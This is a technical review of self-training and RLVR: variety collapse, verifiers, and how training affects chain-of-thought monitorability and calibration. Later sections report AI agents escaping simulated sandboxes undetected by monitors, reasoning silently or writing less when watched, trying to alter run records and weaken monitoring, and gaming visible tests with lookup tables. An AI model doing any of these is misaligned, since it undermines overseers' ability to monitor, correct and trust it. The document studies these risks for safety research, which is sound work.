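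The simplest case of shrinking variety uses a bell curve. Draw $n$ numbers from the curve, fit a new curve to their mean and variance, draw $n$ numbers from the new curve, and repeat. A sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so its average squared distance from its own mean is slightly too small. After $t$ rounds, the expected variance is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2.$$

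With $n = 100$, an average of about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds. A few runs with unusually wide curves raise that average, and only about 13% remains in the median run.

Dividing by $n - 1$ instead of $n$ corrects the underestimate of the variance and keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in a single run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average stays constant only because the variance becomes extremely large in increasingly rare runs.

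They also tested a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text. Each generation wrote continuations of the training passages, and the next generation trained on those. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The model trained on real text scored 34, and training on generated text alone raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10% of the real text was kept in each round, performance worsened only slightly.

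Restarting each generation from a pre-trained model did not prevent the damage. However, the experiment used beam search to generate text, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing tokens at random. Beam search removes unusual text by itself, so the experiment does not test sampling drift alone.

### What a verifier changes

A model can produce good answers without being able to tell which ones are good. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices (numbers that summarise what a matrix does). When the model chose the most probable token at each step, 20.2% of its answers were within 1% of the correct values. When it kept 50 candidate answers per question, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of questions, but the candidate it ranked most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%.

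Feng and colleagues then worked out how good a verifier has to be in an idealised problem with two classes and unlimited data. Suppose that the generator mislabels a share $p$ of examples, and that the verifier keeps correct labels with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. A model trained on the kept examples becomes perfectly accurate if $p$ is below

$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi},$$

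and perfectly inaccurate if $p$ is above it. This is the point at which wrong labels start to outnumber correct ones among the kept examples. If a verifier keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, $p_\star$ is 75%, so it can rescue a generator that is wrong 70% of the time.

The strongest model available is not always the best verifier. In a test on news summaries written by Llama-2, using the newer Llama-3 to select summaries led to worse results than using Llama-2 itself.

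Over many rounds, an imperfect verifier also determines where the model ends up. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* using linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation to data. Their verifier uses a rough estimate of the true relation and accepts data points close enough to it. Early rounds help because filtering removes some of the random error that the first model picked up from its small data set. In the long run, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, and a stricter filter changes only how fast it gets there. If that estimate is slightly wrong, the gains level off and may reverse.

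An image model in the same paper gave results consistent with the early part of this theory. It started from 500 handwritten digits and drew clearer ones after 40 filtered rounds, whereas without the filter its digits degraded badly.

Strict filtering has a drawback even when the verifier is exact, because it leaves fewer examples. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) found that tightening the filter in this case can increase the error when training updates only some of a model's weights. When training updates all the weights, repeated and sufficiently strict filtering shrinks the initial error by a constant factor each round.

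The number of examples per round matters too. In *Spend Wisely*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) proved under fairly general assumptions that if this number stays constant, there is at least a one-quarter probability of a persistent gap between the model's reward and the best possible reward. The gap persists because the sampling noise in each update never fades. In an image-denoising experiment with a constant number of examples per round, the model improved, levelled off and eventually got worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

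They also ran a maths experiment modelled on STaR, using Llama-3-8B and an outcome filter. The questions were variants of GSM8K, some with one or two extra clauses to make them harder. The table gives final accuracy, using the largest of the three constant budgets and the largest of the three linear budgets they tried.

| Kept traces per round | Standard | One extra clause | Two extra clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
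| Before training | 55.6% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Constant | 64.0% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Growing linearly | 64.2% | 40.8% | 19.2% |
| Doubling | 65.7% | 47.3% | 20.7% |

With a constant budget, the model still ended up better at maths than it started. Yang and colleagues chose the doubling schedule after trying several, which may slightly exaggerate its advantage.

### Drift in features that the filter ignores

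These studies measured the quality that the verifier checks. Their consequence for reasoning traces is an inference: checking answers protects accuracy but leaves features that do not affect the answer, such as wording, free to drift, because the answer key has what Yi and colleagues would call a correct centre for answers but not for style.

Suppose a model writes in two styles that reach the right answer equally often. One style might be formal and the other informal, or one might mention a hint in the prompt and the other omit it. The model starts out using each style half the time. Each round keeps 50 correct traces, and the next model reproduces the mix it was trained on. The 50 will rarely split exactly 25 to 25. If 28 are formal, the next model writes formally 56% of the time, and later rounds have no tendency to return to an even split.

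Let $p$ be the share of formal traces, and measure variety by $H = 2p(1-p)$, the chance that two traces picked at random differ in style. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[H_{t+1} \mid H_t] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{50}\right) H_t,$$

which is the same shrinkage as for the bell curve. Expected variety halves in about 34 rounds, and after about 70 rounds on average only one style is left. Each style has an even chance of winning. If one had started at 10%, it would have won 10% of the time.

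Population geneticists use this calculation, the Wright–Fisher model, for gene variants that neither help nor harm the organism. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proved that it exactly describes how word frequencies change when a simple word-frequency model trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered text.

Fifty traces is a very small training set. With 5,000 traces, variety would take about 3,500 rounds to halve, and STaR and ReST-EM run only a few. In those methods, sampling drift should therefore matter mainly for rare features and for habits tied to a narrow kind of question.

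RLVR makes many more updates from small groups, and it may also reinforce whichever style is already most common. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that under GRPO, a more common solution appears in more samples and so gets a larger total update. For two correct solutions with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the expected change in $\log(\pi_1/\pi_2)$ is proportional to $\pi_1 - \pi_2$, so a small lead grows. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, so training has few chances to reinforce it.

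Lochab and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with three correct outputs. Even when all three started out equally likely, training collapsed to an arbitrary one of them. A language model is more complicated because its outputs share the same weights. The closest evidence from a real language model comes from repeated runs by Feng, Goodman and colleagues, in which the frequency of the meaningless polite phrase varied widely.

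### What slows the drift

Replacing only part of the training set each round slows the drift. If 25 of the 50 traces are new each round and the other 25 preserve the old mix, expected variety takes about 69 rounds to halve under Riis's formula, instead of 34. Expected variety still shrinks towards zero, because the old traces drift too.

Fresh data from a fixed source has a stronger effect. If 5 of the 50 traces come from people who use both styles equally, expected variety levels off at about 90% of its starting value. Restarting from the base model can work the same way, to the extent that its tendencies survive fine-tuning. But if the training set contains only one style, a restarted model can still learn to write only in that style. Shumailov and colleagues saw degradation despite restarting.

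A KL penalty, which keeps a model close to a reference model, can preserve the base model's mix of correct traces. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) shows that a penalty of strength $\beta$ leaves only one optimum. There, the probability of an output $y$ is proportional to $a(y)\,e^{v(y)/\beta}$, where $a(y)$ is its probability under the base model and $v(y)$ is its reward. All correct traces get the same exponential factor, so their probabilities relative to each other don't change. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the optimum approaches the base model restricted to correct outputs.

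*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), however, proves that when one strategy's expected reward exceeds the others' by enough relative to the penalty weight $\beta$, the optimal policy under the penalty puts nearly all its probability on that strategy. With expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 and $\beta = 0.02$, the odds in favour of the better strategy grow by a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 148.

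The two results differ because they make different assumptions about what training can change. Dymetman's optimum removes the failed traces within each strategy, so both strategies then always succeed. The other theorem treats each strategy's success rate as fixed. Real training is probably somewhere in between, and it may never reach either optimum. Many RLVR runs also have no KL penalty, and in others, such as R1-Zero's, the reference model changes.

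### Whether RLVR adds abilities or concentrates existing ones

Reasoning models lose variety during RLVR, and researchers disagree about what this means for their abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which found that base models overtook trained ones when given enough attempts. They also found that Pass@256 fell as training went on, and concluded that RLVR makes a model favor solutions it could already produce and lose some of the rarer ones.

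Lucky guesses do not fully explain their result, because the pattern also appeared in programming, where lucky passes are rare. They also read the correct-answer traces for the hardest GSM8K questions that each model could still solve. The base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23. On AIME, however, the trained model scored higher on the stricter CoT-Pass@K measure.

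Several later papers support the view that training mostly concentrates existing abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved each at least once in 64 attempts. But GSM8K is easy, and in a separate run that continued for 2,000 more steps, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, which the paper counts as a modest gain in reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes a model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

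Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a model can gain new abilities even as the total number of problems it can solve falls. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of maths problems. It learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) similarly reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of problems and gained 5.4%.

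Their explanation is that most updates go to problems the model can already solve. If one of eight samples is correct, the estimated chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (Pass@256) is $1 - (7/8)^{256}$, which is almost exactly 1. Further training can't improve that figure, but it can still narrow the model's output. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

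Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight samples had failed. Standard GRPO gets no signal from these groups, so their version had to penalise every failed trace. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks, which is good evidence that rewarding answers does not inevitably reduce variety.

It is harder to tell whether the newly solved problems were beyond the base model. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If training raised its success rate to 1 in 10, it would seem to have gained a new ability, even though it could already solve the problem occasionally. Either way, the improvement is large for a user. These studies also used open models with at most 32 billion weights, so they do not show a limit on what larger models can learn from longer training.

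The narrowing itself is better established. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured it on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution, so they could calculate the share that a model found in 320 attempts.

| Training run | Accuracy, early to late | Share of solutions found, early to late |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.1% to 28.5% | 33.7% to 11.1% |
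| GRPO | 12.1% to 42.9% | 46.7% to 26.8% |

The early figures come from checkpoints that had already learned the answer format. Before training, the PPO model found only 9.7% of solutions because it rarely wrote a valid answer. Variety therefore rose and then fell, and the final PPO model still found slightly more solutions than the untrained one.

Most of the loss occurred in the choice of the first number and operation. The late PPO model completed solutions with rarely chosen openings 1.8% of the time on its own, but 21.2% of the time when Zhou and Li supplied the opening, so it could still finish many of these solutions but had largely stopped starting them. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning kept more than twice the PPO model's coverage, so the loss depends on the training method.

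Some Countdown solutions are easier to carry out than others, so some of this narrowing is selection for more reliable methods instead of random drift. No one counted styles of wording, either. The experiments therefore support the inference about traces only indirectly, by showing that outcome rewards don't preserve alternatives that would also pass. Less variety is not always bad for a reader, since Xiong and colleagues found that narrower outputs tended to go with more disclosure of hints.

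### Confidence after self-training

Grading with an answer key also leaves a model's confidence unchecked, which matters for honesty because a model that sounds sure of a doubtful answer misleads its reader. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPICAR* that STaR-style training harms calibration because it uses only successful traces. The model never trains on its own failures, so it gets little help in telling them from successes.

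They trained six models on MATH for three rounds. After each answer, they asked the model whether it was correct and took the probability of "yes", relative to "no", as its confidence. To measure calibration, they sorted the $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averaged the gaps between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

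A score of 0 is perfect. A model that is always 90% confident but right 60% of the time scores 0.3.

The EpiCaR method trains the model to solve problems from its correct traces, as STaR does. It also trains the model to judge its correct and incorrect traces, answering "yes" or "no".

| Model | Before training | STaR | EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
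| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

The harm from STaR was not consistent across these scores, although Yeom and colleagues describe it that way. Calibration got much worse in Qwen-3-4B, slightly worse in two other models and slightly better in the remaining three. Even Qwen-3-4B became better at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. STaR also reduced that model's calibration error from 0.364 to 0.099 on GSM8K, which was not part of the training.

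EpiCaR had lower calibration error than STaR in the four larger models and higher error in the two smallest. Its gains suggest that failed traces, which an outcome filter throws away, contain useful information about when to doubt an answer. The test measures only the confidence a model reports when asked afterwards, so a trace could still express certainty that the model's later "yes" or "no" does not support.

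## What one model passes to the next through its traces

In STaR, each round trains on text that the previous round's model wrote, so a habit of wording can pass from round to round whether or not it helps. Zelikman and colleagues saw later traces drift from the style of the original worked examples, though much less when those examples stayed in the prompt. Removing the examples after the first round did not substantially change final performance, but the researchers kept them by default.

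Two runs can be about equally accurate and still produce traces in different styles, so the outcome filter did not determine how they were written. For CommonsenseQA, the ten worked examples were the only explanations written by people. Showing them in every round gave the model a fixed reference for style, which an answer key cannot provide. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a company trains a new model on an old one's traces.

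### How a habit travels

Developers commonly turn a base model into a reasoning model by fine-tuning it on long traces and then applying RLVR, as Xiong and colleagues describe. If an older model wrote those traces, fine-tuning makes all of their tokens more probable, including filler, odd words and arguments that don't mention a hint the older model used. Keeping only the traces that reach correct answers does not remove habits that appear equally often in right and wrong traces.

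Suppose that a share $q$ of the old model's traces contain a phrase with no effect on the answer, and that the phrase appears in a share $h$ of traces written by people. If people wrote a fraction $\lambda$ of the new model's starting traces and the old model wrote the rest, the new model begins with

$$q' = \lambda h + (1-\lambda)\,q.$$

RLVR then leaves $q'$ unchanged on average, because the phrase does not affect the reward. Each generation keeps a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the distance from human usage. With 10% human traces, 59% of that distance remains after five generations. Without human traces, all of it remains. These figures exclude the random drift described in the last section. Later models can inherit the phrase even if the first model's reason for using it no longer applies. For example, an early model might have had to write out every addition, and a stronger successor could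 copy the practice without needing it.

*CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) suggests that a model can learn a stronger model's skills without adopting its reasoning style. The researchers trained small "student" models on a stronger "teacher" model's actions, left the reasoning part of each example empty, and penalised the student for drifting from its initial behaviour on samples of its own text. When they switched reasoning back on, the student acted like the teacher but reasoned in its own style. With Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher, Qwen3-4B's success rate on AppWorld, a test of long multi-step tasks, rose from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%.

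The method also worked with GPT-5.6 Luna, whose raw traces OpenAI hides. Training on the model's visible outputs and OpenAI's summaries of its reasoning raised the same student's score from 7% to 48%. Hiding raw traces therefore keeps others from copying their exact wording, but not much of the skill. Because the drift penalty also protected the student's style, the experiment does not show that leaving out the teacher's traces would be enough to preserve that style.

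Passing traces from one model to the next could also help keep them readable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* calls natural language a good local optimum for traces, partly because models can learn from each other's traces. This is a reason to expect traces to keep ordinary vocabulary and grammar, but it has no bearing on whether they mention hints.

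### Company statements and outside guesses

In one case DeepSeek has documented, R1's training started with traces from its predecessor, R1-Zero. Another DeepSeek model had rewritten those traces and people had checked them, so R1 learned a deliberately edited version of R1-Zero's style.

The idea that OpenAI's later models took their style from o3 is a conjecture. Shared odd vocabulary would not prove it, because models from one company may have similar base models and reinforcement learning, which could produce the same habit independently. This seems to happen with "metagaming", OpenAI's term for reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen. The company reports that metagaming increased during some reinforcement learning for capabilities in o3 and newer models. A habit that grows during a model's own reinforcement learning is not wholly inherited, although training on an older model's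 traces could make it more common at the start.

OpenAI could test the conjecture about o3 by counting the odd words in a later model's output just before its reinforcement learning began. If the words were already common, earlier training put them there, and the company could check whether that training included o3's traces. If they appeared only afterwards, inheritance from o3 would be a poor explanation.

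A company's statement about how it rewarded a model also doesn't cover what the model may have inherited from another model's traces. OpenAI aims not to grade traces during reinforcement learning, and says that the accidental grading that affected several other models did not affect GPT-5.5. But if GPT-5.5's training data included traces from an affected model, it could still have picked up some of the effect. Anthropic has said that some of its training runs exposed traces to rewards. A later Claude model initially trained on traces from those runs could start with a style shaped by those rewards, even if its own rewards ignored the trace. This doesn't show that either case occurred, but a full account of a model's traces would have to cover where its training examples came from as well as how the company rewarded it.

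### OpenAI's study of four causes

In its November 10, 2026 study, OpenAI linked better pre-training and some architecture changes to more reasoning without a trace. It linked reinforcement learning and model-generated data to more control by the model over what its trace contains (controllability). The researchers used both abilities as proxies for monitorability. A model that reasons well without a trace can do more before any of its reasoning has to appear in text. A controllable model may need to reason in writing but still be able to keep a particular subject out of the text.

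The finding about model-generated data suggests that training on other models' text can pass on an ability as well as a vocabulary. One possible reason is that this data contains a great deal of text written to follow instructions, which may teach a model to shape its own text on request. If so, the effect should depend on which model wrote the data and what instructions it followed.

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model may write out its reasoning by habit even when it could solve the problem silently. It may also be able to avoid a word when instructed to, yet never try to hide anything without being asked. The researchers' expectation that monitoring will get harder still matters for OpenAI's plans, because the company describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

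### Control over the trace

Eight months earlier, models had seemed to have reassuringly little control over their reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) introduced a test called CoT-Control. It combines more than 13,000 problems from existing benchmarks with instructions about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase, avoiding certain keywords, or adding a given word to each sentence. The score is the share of traces that follow the instructions.

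The 13 reasoning models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They usually understood the instruction, and often wrote in the trace that they were breaking it but kept doing so. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. The researchers also searched automatically for prompts that increased control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

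In that study, reinforcement learning seemed to reduce control. A 7-billion-weight OLMo-3 model's score fell more than tenfold while it trained on mathematics. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase control. Both results can hold if the effect depends on the training tasks. A reward for correct maths answers doesn't depend on whether the model follows instructions about its wording, so that ability could weaken through disuse. Reinforcement learning that includes many kinds of instruction could strengthen it.

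Length probably explains part of the March result too. The same study found that control fell when models reasoned for longer, and a rule that applies to every sentence is harder to keep in a long trace. If a model has an independent 99% chance of obeying the rule in each sentence, it has a 37% chance of obeying it throughout a 100-sentence trace and about a 1 in 23,000 chance throughout a 1,000-sentence trace. A model whose traces grow during training could therefore score lower without getting worse at following the rule in each sentence.

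Control also has not risen steadily from one model to the next. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its trace better than all current models, and that nobody knew this at its release because CoT-Control did not yet exist. Gemini models, including some weaker ones, generally score higher than OpenAI's. Another commenter suspected that Gemini 3.1 Pro is an outlier in several ways. The trend among OpenAI's models alone would therefore be a poor guide to the industry.

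### Reasoning without a trace

Better pre-training means lower perplexity, the measure used in the collapse experiments. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens.

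Lower perplexity should bring more silent reasoning, plausibly because people leave steps out when they write. If a textbook prints "264 + 964 =" and then the sum without showing any working, a model can assign the sum a high probability only by adding the numbers internally. Pre-training therefore rewards unwritten calculation wherever the text skips a step, long before a developer applies an outcome filter.

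The evidence so far is a correlation across models. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results showing that a base model's perplexity is strongly correlated with what the fine-tuned model can later do without a trace. OpenAI has published this relationship for its own models, measuring ability as a time horizon, the length of task a model can manage. draganover asks other leading developers to do the same. The correlation shows that much of the later ability can be predicted before outcome-based training begins, but not that perplexity itself is the cause, because base models with lower perplexity may also differ in size, data and design.

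Architecture is a separate cause. A looped transformer sends its internal activity through the same layers several times before it produces a token, which weakens the argument that long reasoning has to pass through the trace. With 50 layers and four loops, a model does 200 layers of serial computation per token, none of which a reader can see. draganover notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer.

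Safety researchers quickly noticed a change when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reported that the model seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. He is an author of both the November study and the 2025 position paper that called for developers to measure and report monitorability.

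### The AI Security Institute's tests of successive models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured the change. In May 2026 it predicted that the foundations of AI oversight would erode, and Taylor and colleagues followed up in their technical report of December 2. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its working. The researchers rated each problem by estimating how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no earlier model tested got beyond about 6 minutes. The times are estimates and the test covers only mathematics, but a nearly sevenfold increase is too large to dismiss as estimation error.

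In a second test, models were told to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled over tens of thousands of words, as one would expect, since a longer trace gives more chances to slip. AISI limits this finding to cases where a model is explicitly told to omit something, and gives no figure for how often models omit things in ordinary use.

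For the third result, AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their traces. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually carried out succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for an undisclosed newer model, code-named DERWENT.

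These percentages leave out refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its episodes. If each remaining episode contained one attempt, about 16% of all episodes ended in an undetected escape. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Because it never read the traces, the result doesn't show whether they had become less honest or less readable, but it does make good traces more valuable. In OpenAI's earlier tests for *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that saw only the trace did surprisingly well compared with those that saw only actions and final outputs, and monitors that saw everything usually did best.

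Models also seem more alert to being watched. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in a trace that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote much less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored. Longer traces are generally easier to monitor, so a model that writes less could become harder to monitor without writing anything false.

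Google DeepMind itself acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked fall in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents also tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. The outside evaluator METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

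### Why the trend has no single cause

Each new generation of models has had more reinforcement learning and seems harder to monitor, but these results do not isolate the accumulated effect of training on correct answers. Successive models also differ in their pre-training data, size, architecture and starting traces, and AISI tested the finished models. The largest change it found was a jump in the ability to do mathematics without a trace, an ability that OpenAI linked to pre-training and architecture rather than reinforcement learning. An earlier OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, also counts against blaming reinforcement learning alone. It found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, although it predates Astra and cannot rule out a larger effect in newer models.

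Reinforcement learning also differs from an outcome filter. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a LessWrong post, describes four stages in the training of Qwen. The developers first removed incomprehensible text, among other faults, from the starting data, then used RLVR on difficult questions. Third, they fine-tuned the model to answer without a trace when the prompt contained certain tags. Fourth, they used reinforcement learning on 20 kinds of task to improve instruction following, agentic work and agreement with human preferences. The third stage could directly improve performance without a trace, and the fourth could plausibly affect control over the trace. Comparing Qwen before and after all four stages therefore can't separate the effects of RLVR from those of the other three.

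The causes also interact. As the formula for a single trace showed, an outcome filter favours one trace over another only if the answer depends on what the model wrote. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of problems that take a strong student 5, 20 and 60 minutes. A model that can silently solve problems of up to 6 minutes needs its trace for two-thirds of the set, while a model with a limit of 40 minutes needs it for only a third. The filter therefore puts much less pressure on the stronger model to write useful traces, even though the reward, answer key and questions are the same. The puzzle results of Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues fit this pattern. Better pre-training may change the effect of outcome-based training. If so, the trend can't be divided into fixed shares for each cause.

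Outsiders have few ways to separate these causes. OpenAI has added results from one set of monitorability tests to its published reports for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This makes the models easier to compare, but their training still differs. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators: how natural traces are, how faithful they are, how well monitors detect problems, and how much reading the trace improves detection. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four.

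Checkpoints from a single model's training are more informative. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* uses them to trace changes in concealment to particular stages of OLMo-3's training. This design still doesn't show what effect inherited traces have, because every later checkpoint builds on the same starting traces. A fuller experiment would fine-tune copies of two base models of different quality on two sets of traces, one from an older model and one that people had rewritten to remove that model's verbal habits. Testing all four copies before and after the same RLVR would show how outcome-based training changes each one, and whether the change depends on the base model or on the traces it inherited.

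## Filters and rewards that also judge the trace

An outcome filter's reward depends only on the question and the answer. To improve the traces too, developers can give the model better examples before reinforcement learning, change how each update uses the trace, or add a term $m$ that scores the trace:

$$R = r(x,a) + \lambda\, m(x,c,a).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the trace counts. Prover-verifier games and DeepSeek's language reward scored the trace to make it more legible. Other researchers have tried to improve causal dependence, soundness and honesty, usually one at a time.

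### Better examples before RLVR

Yu and colleagues suspected that some traces contributed little to the answer after RLVR because the model could not write useful ones before training. They picked eight puzzles, such as rotating a matrix or solving a small sudoku, on which causal importance (CIR) and sufficiency (SR) had both ended near zero. They had o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, explain the steps as if teaching a student. Then they fine-tuned the small model on a few of these explanations, with the final answers left out, and ran ordinary RLVR.

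| Example traces before RLVR | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached 50% to 63% with the larger example sets. An outcome filter can only amplify traces that the model already samples, so even a few good examples can change which traces it can select from. But the examples also taught the model how to solve the puzzles, which could account for much of the gain in accuracy.

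The method requires a stronger model, and the student may pick up that model's verbal habits along with its reasoning methods. CIR and SR don't show whether the steps are true or whether the trained model would mention a hint.

### Rewards for causal importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues also tried adding either SR or CIR to the outcome reward, which avoids the need for expert traces. To save computation, they measured CIR at every tenth of the trace instead of at every token. With a weight of 1, both scores rose and accuracy stayed about the same as under ordinary RLVR. Rewarding one score generally raised the other. On tasks the model could almost never solve, the added rewards did not reliably improve accuracy, because they contain no information about the solution.

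At that weight, a wrong answer with a sufficient trace gets the same reward as a right answer with an insufficient one. A model could inflate its SR score by copying the question into its trace, because the verifier would then have the question in both conditions. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter score, computed after deleting paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

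CIR has a different loophole. In the earlier example, the score was about eight times higher when the decisive step came late in the trace than when it came early. A model could raise its score by putting padding before that step, without depending more on the trace. The paper's samples show no sign of this, since traces trained with the added rewards contained more task-specific steps.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

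Jia and colleagues kept the reward as it was and changed how GRPO-style training adjusts the weights. They tried four methods:

- The *update mask* stops the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt while the program computes the update.
- The *gradient mask* leaves that computation alone but blocks the learning signal that would strengthen attention from the answer to the prompt.
- *CoT Gradient* lets only the trace's positions contribute directly to the change in weights. This is the method that stopped disclosure from declining in the mathematics run described earlier.
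- *FACT* disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, in the direction that does most harm, so that a direct route from prompt to answer becomes less reliable.

In the arithmetic task with a professor's guess, all four methods made traces mention the guess much more often. To find out whether those mentions mattered, Jia and colleagues changed the guess either in the prompt or in the trace. They measured how far each change shifted the answer's probabilities, using the KL divergence, and combined the two shifts:

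$$\frac{|\mathrm{KL}_{\text{trace}}| - |\mathrm{KL}_{\text{prompt}}|}{|\mathrm{KL}_{\text{trace}}| + |\mathrm{KL}_{\text{prompt}}|}.$$

The result is 1 if only the change in the trace matters and −1 if only the change in the prompt does. Ordinary training pushed it below zero. Both masks and CoT Gradient kept it near or above zero, so in this task the models that disclosed more also depended more on the trace.

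The methods did much less to stop the misbehaviour itself. In the program-repair task, models under every method learned to pass nearly all the visible tests, often by using a table of expected outputs. They passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. Three of the methods made the model write this plan in its trace, but the gradient mask did not. In the mathematics run, CoT Gradient left the model about as likely to follow a wrong hint as before, but around 90% of the traces that followed one now mentioned it at least implicitly.

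These methods use no judge, so the model has no trace score to exploit. But the two masks need time and memory that grow with the square of the text's length, which made them impractical for the 7-billion-parameter model. CoT Gradient needs much less compute. None of the four methods checks whether the steps are sound or easy to read.

### Checking each step against evidence

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) targeted soundness in *FaithRL*. Each task gives a model several documents and a question that requires combining facts from at least two of them. A second model checks whether the necessary evidence supports each step. Like Nie and colleagues, they call a supported step "faithful".

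The check corrects GRPO's uniform credit. In the earlier example with two correct traces out of eight, the setting that worked best for Gui and colleagues would keep the advantage for some steps and cancel it for others:

| Step | In a correct trace | In a wrong trace |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | +1.73 | 0 |
| Unsupported | 0 | −0.58 |

A lucky false step gains nothing, and a good step in a failed attempt loses nothing.

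FaithRL also changes the reward for answers. If the untrained model answers correctly at rate $x_0$ and wrongly at rate $y_0$, a correct answer gets a reward of $y_0$, a wrong one gets $-x_0$, and "I don't know" in response to an answerable question gets 0. Guessing on such a question therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right exceeds $x_0/(x_0+y_0)$. Qwen2.5-7B started with 59.2% right and 16.3% wrong on MuSiQue, the training benchmark, so its threshold was 78%.

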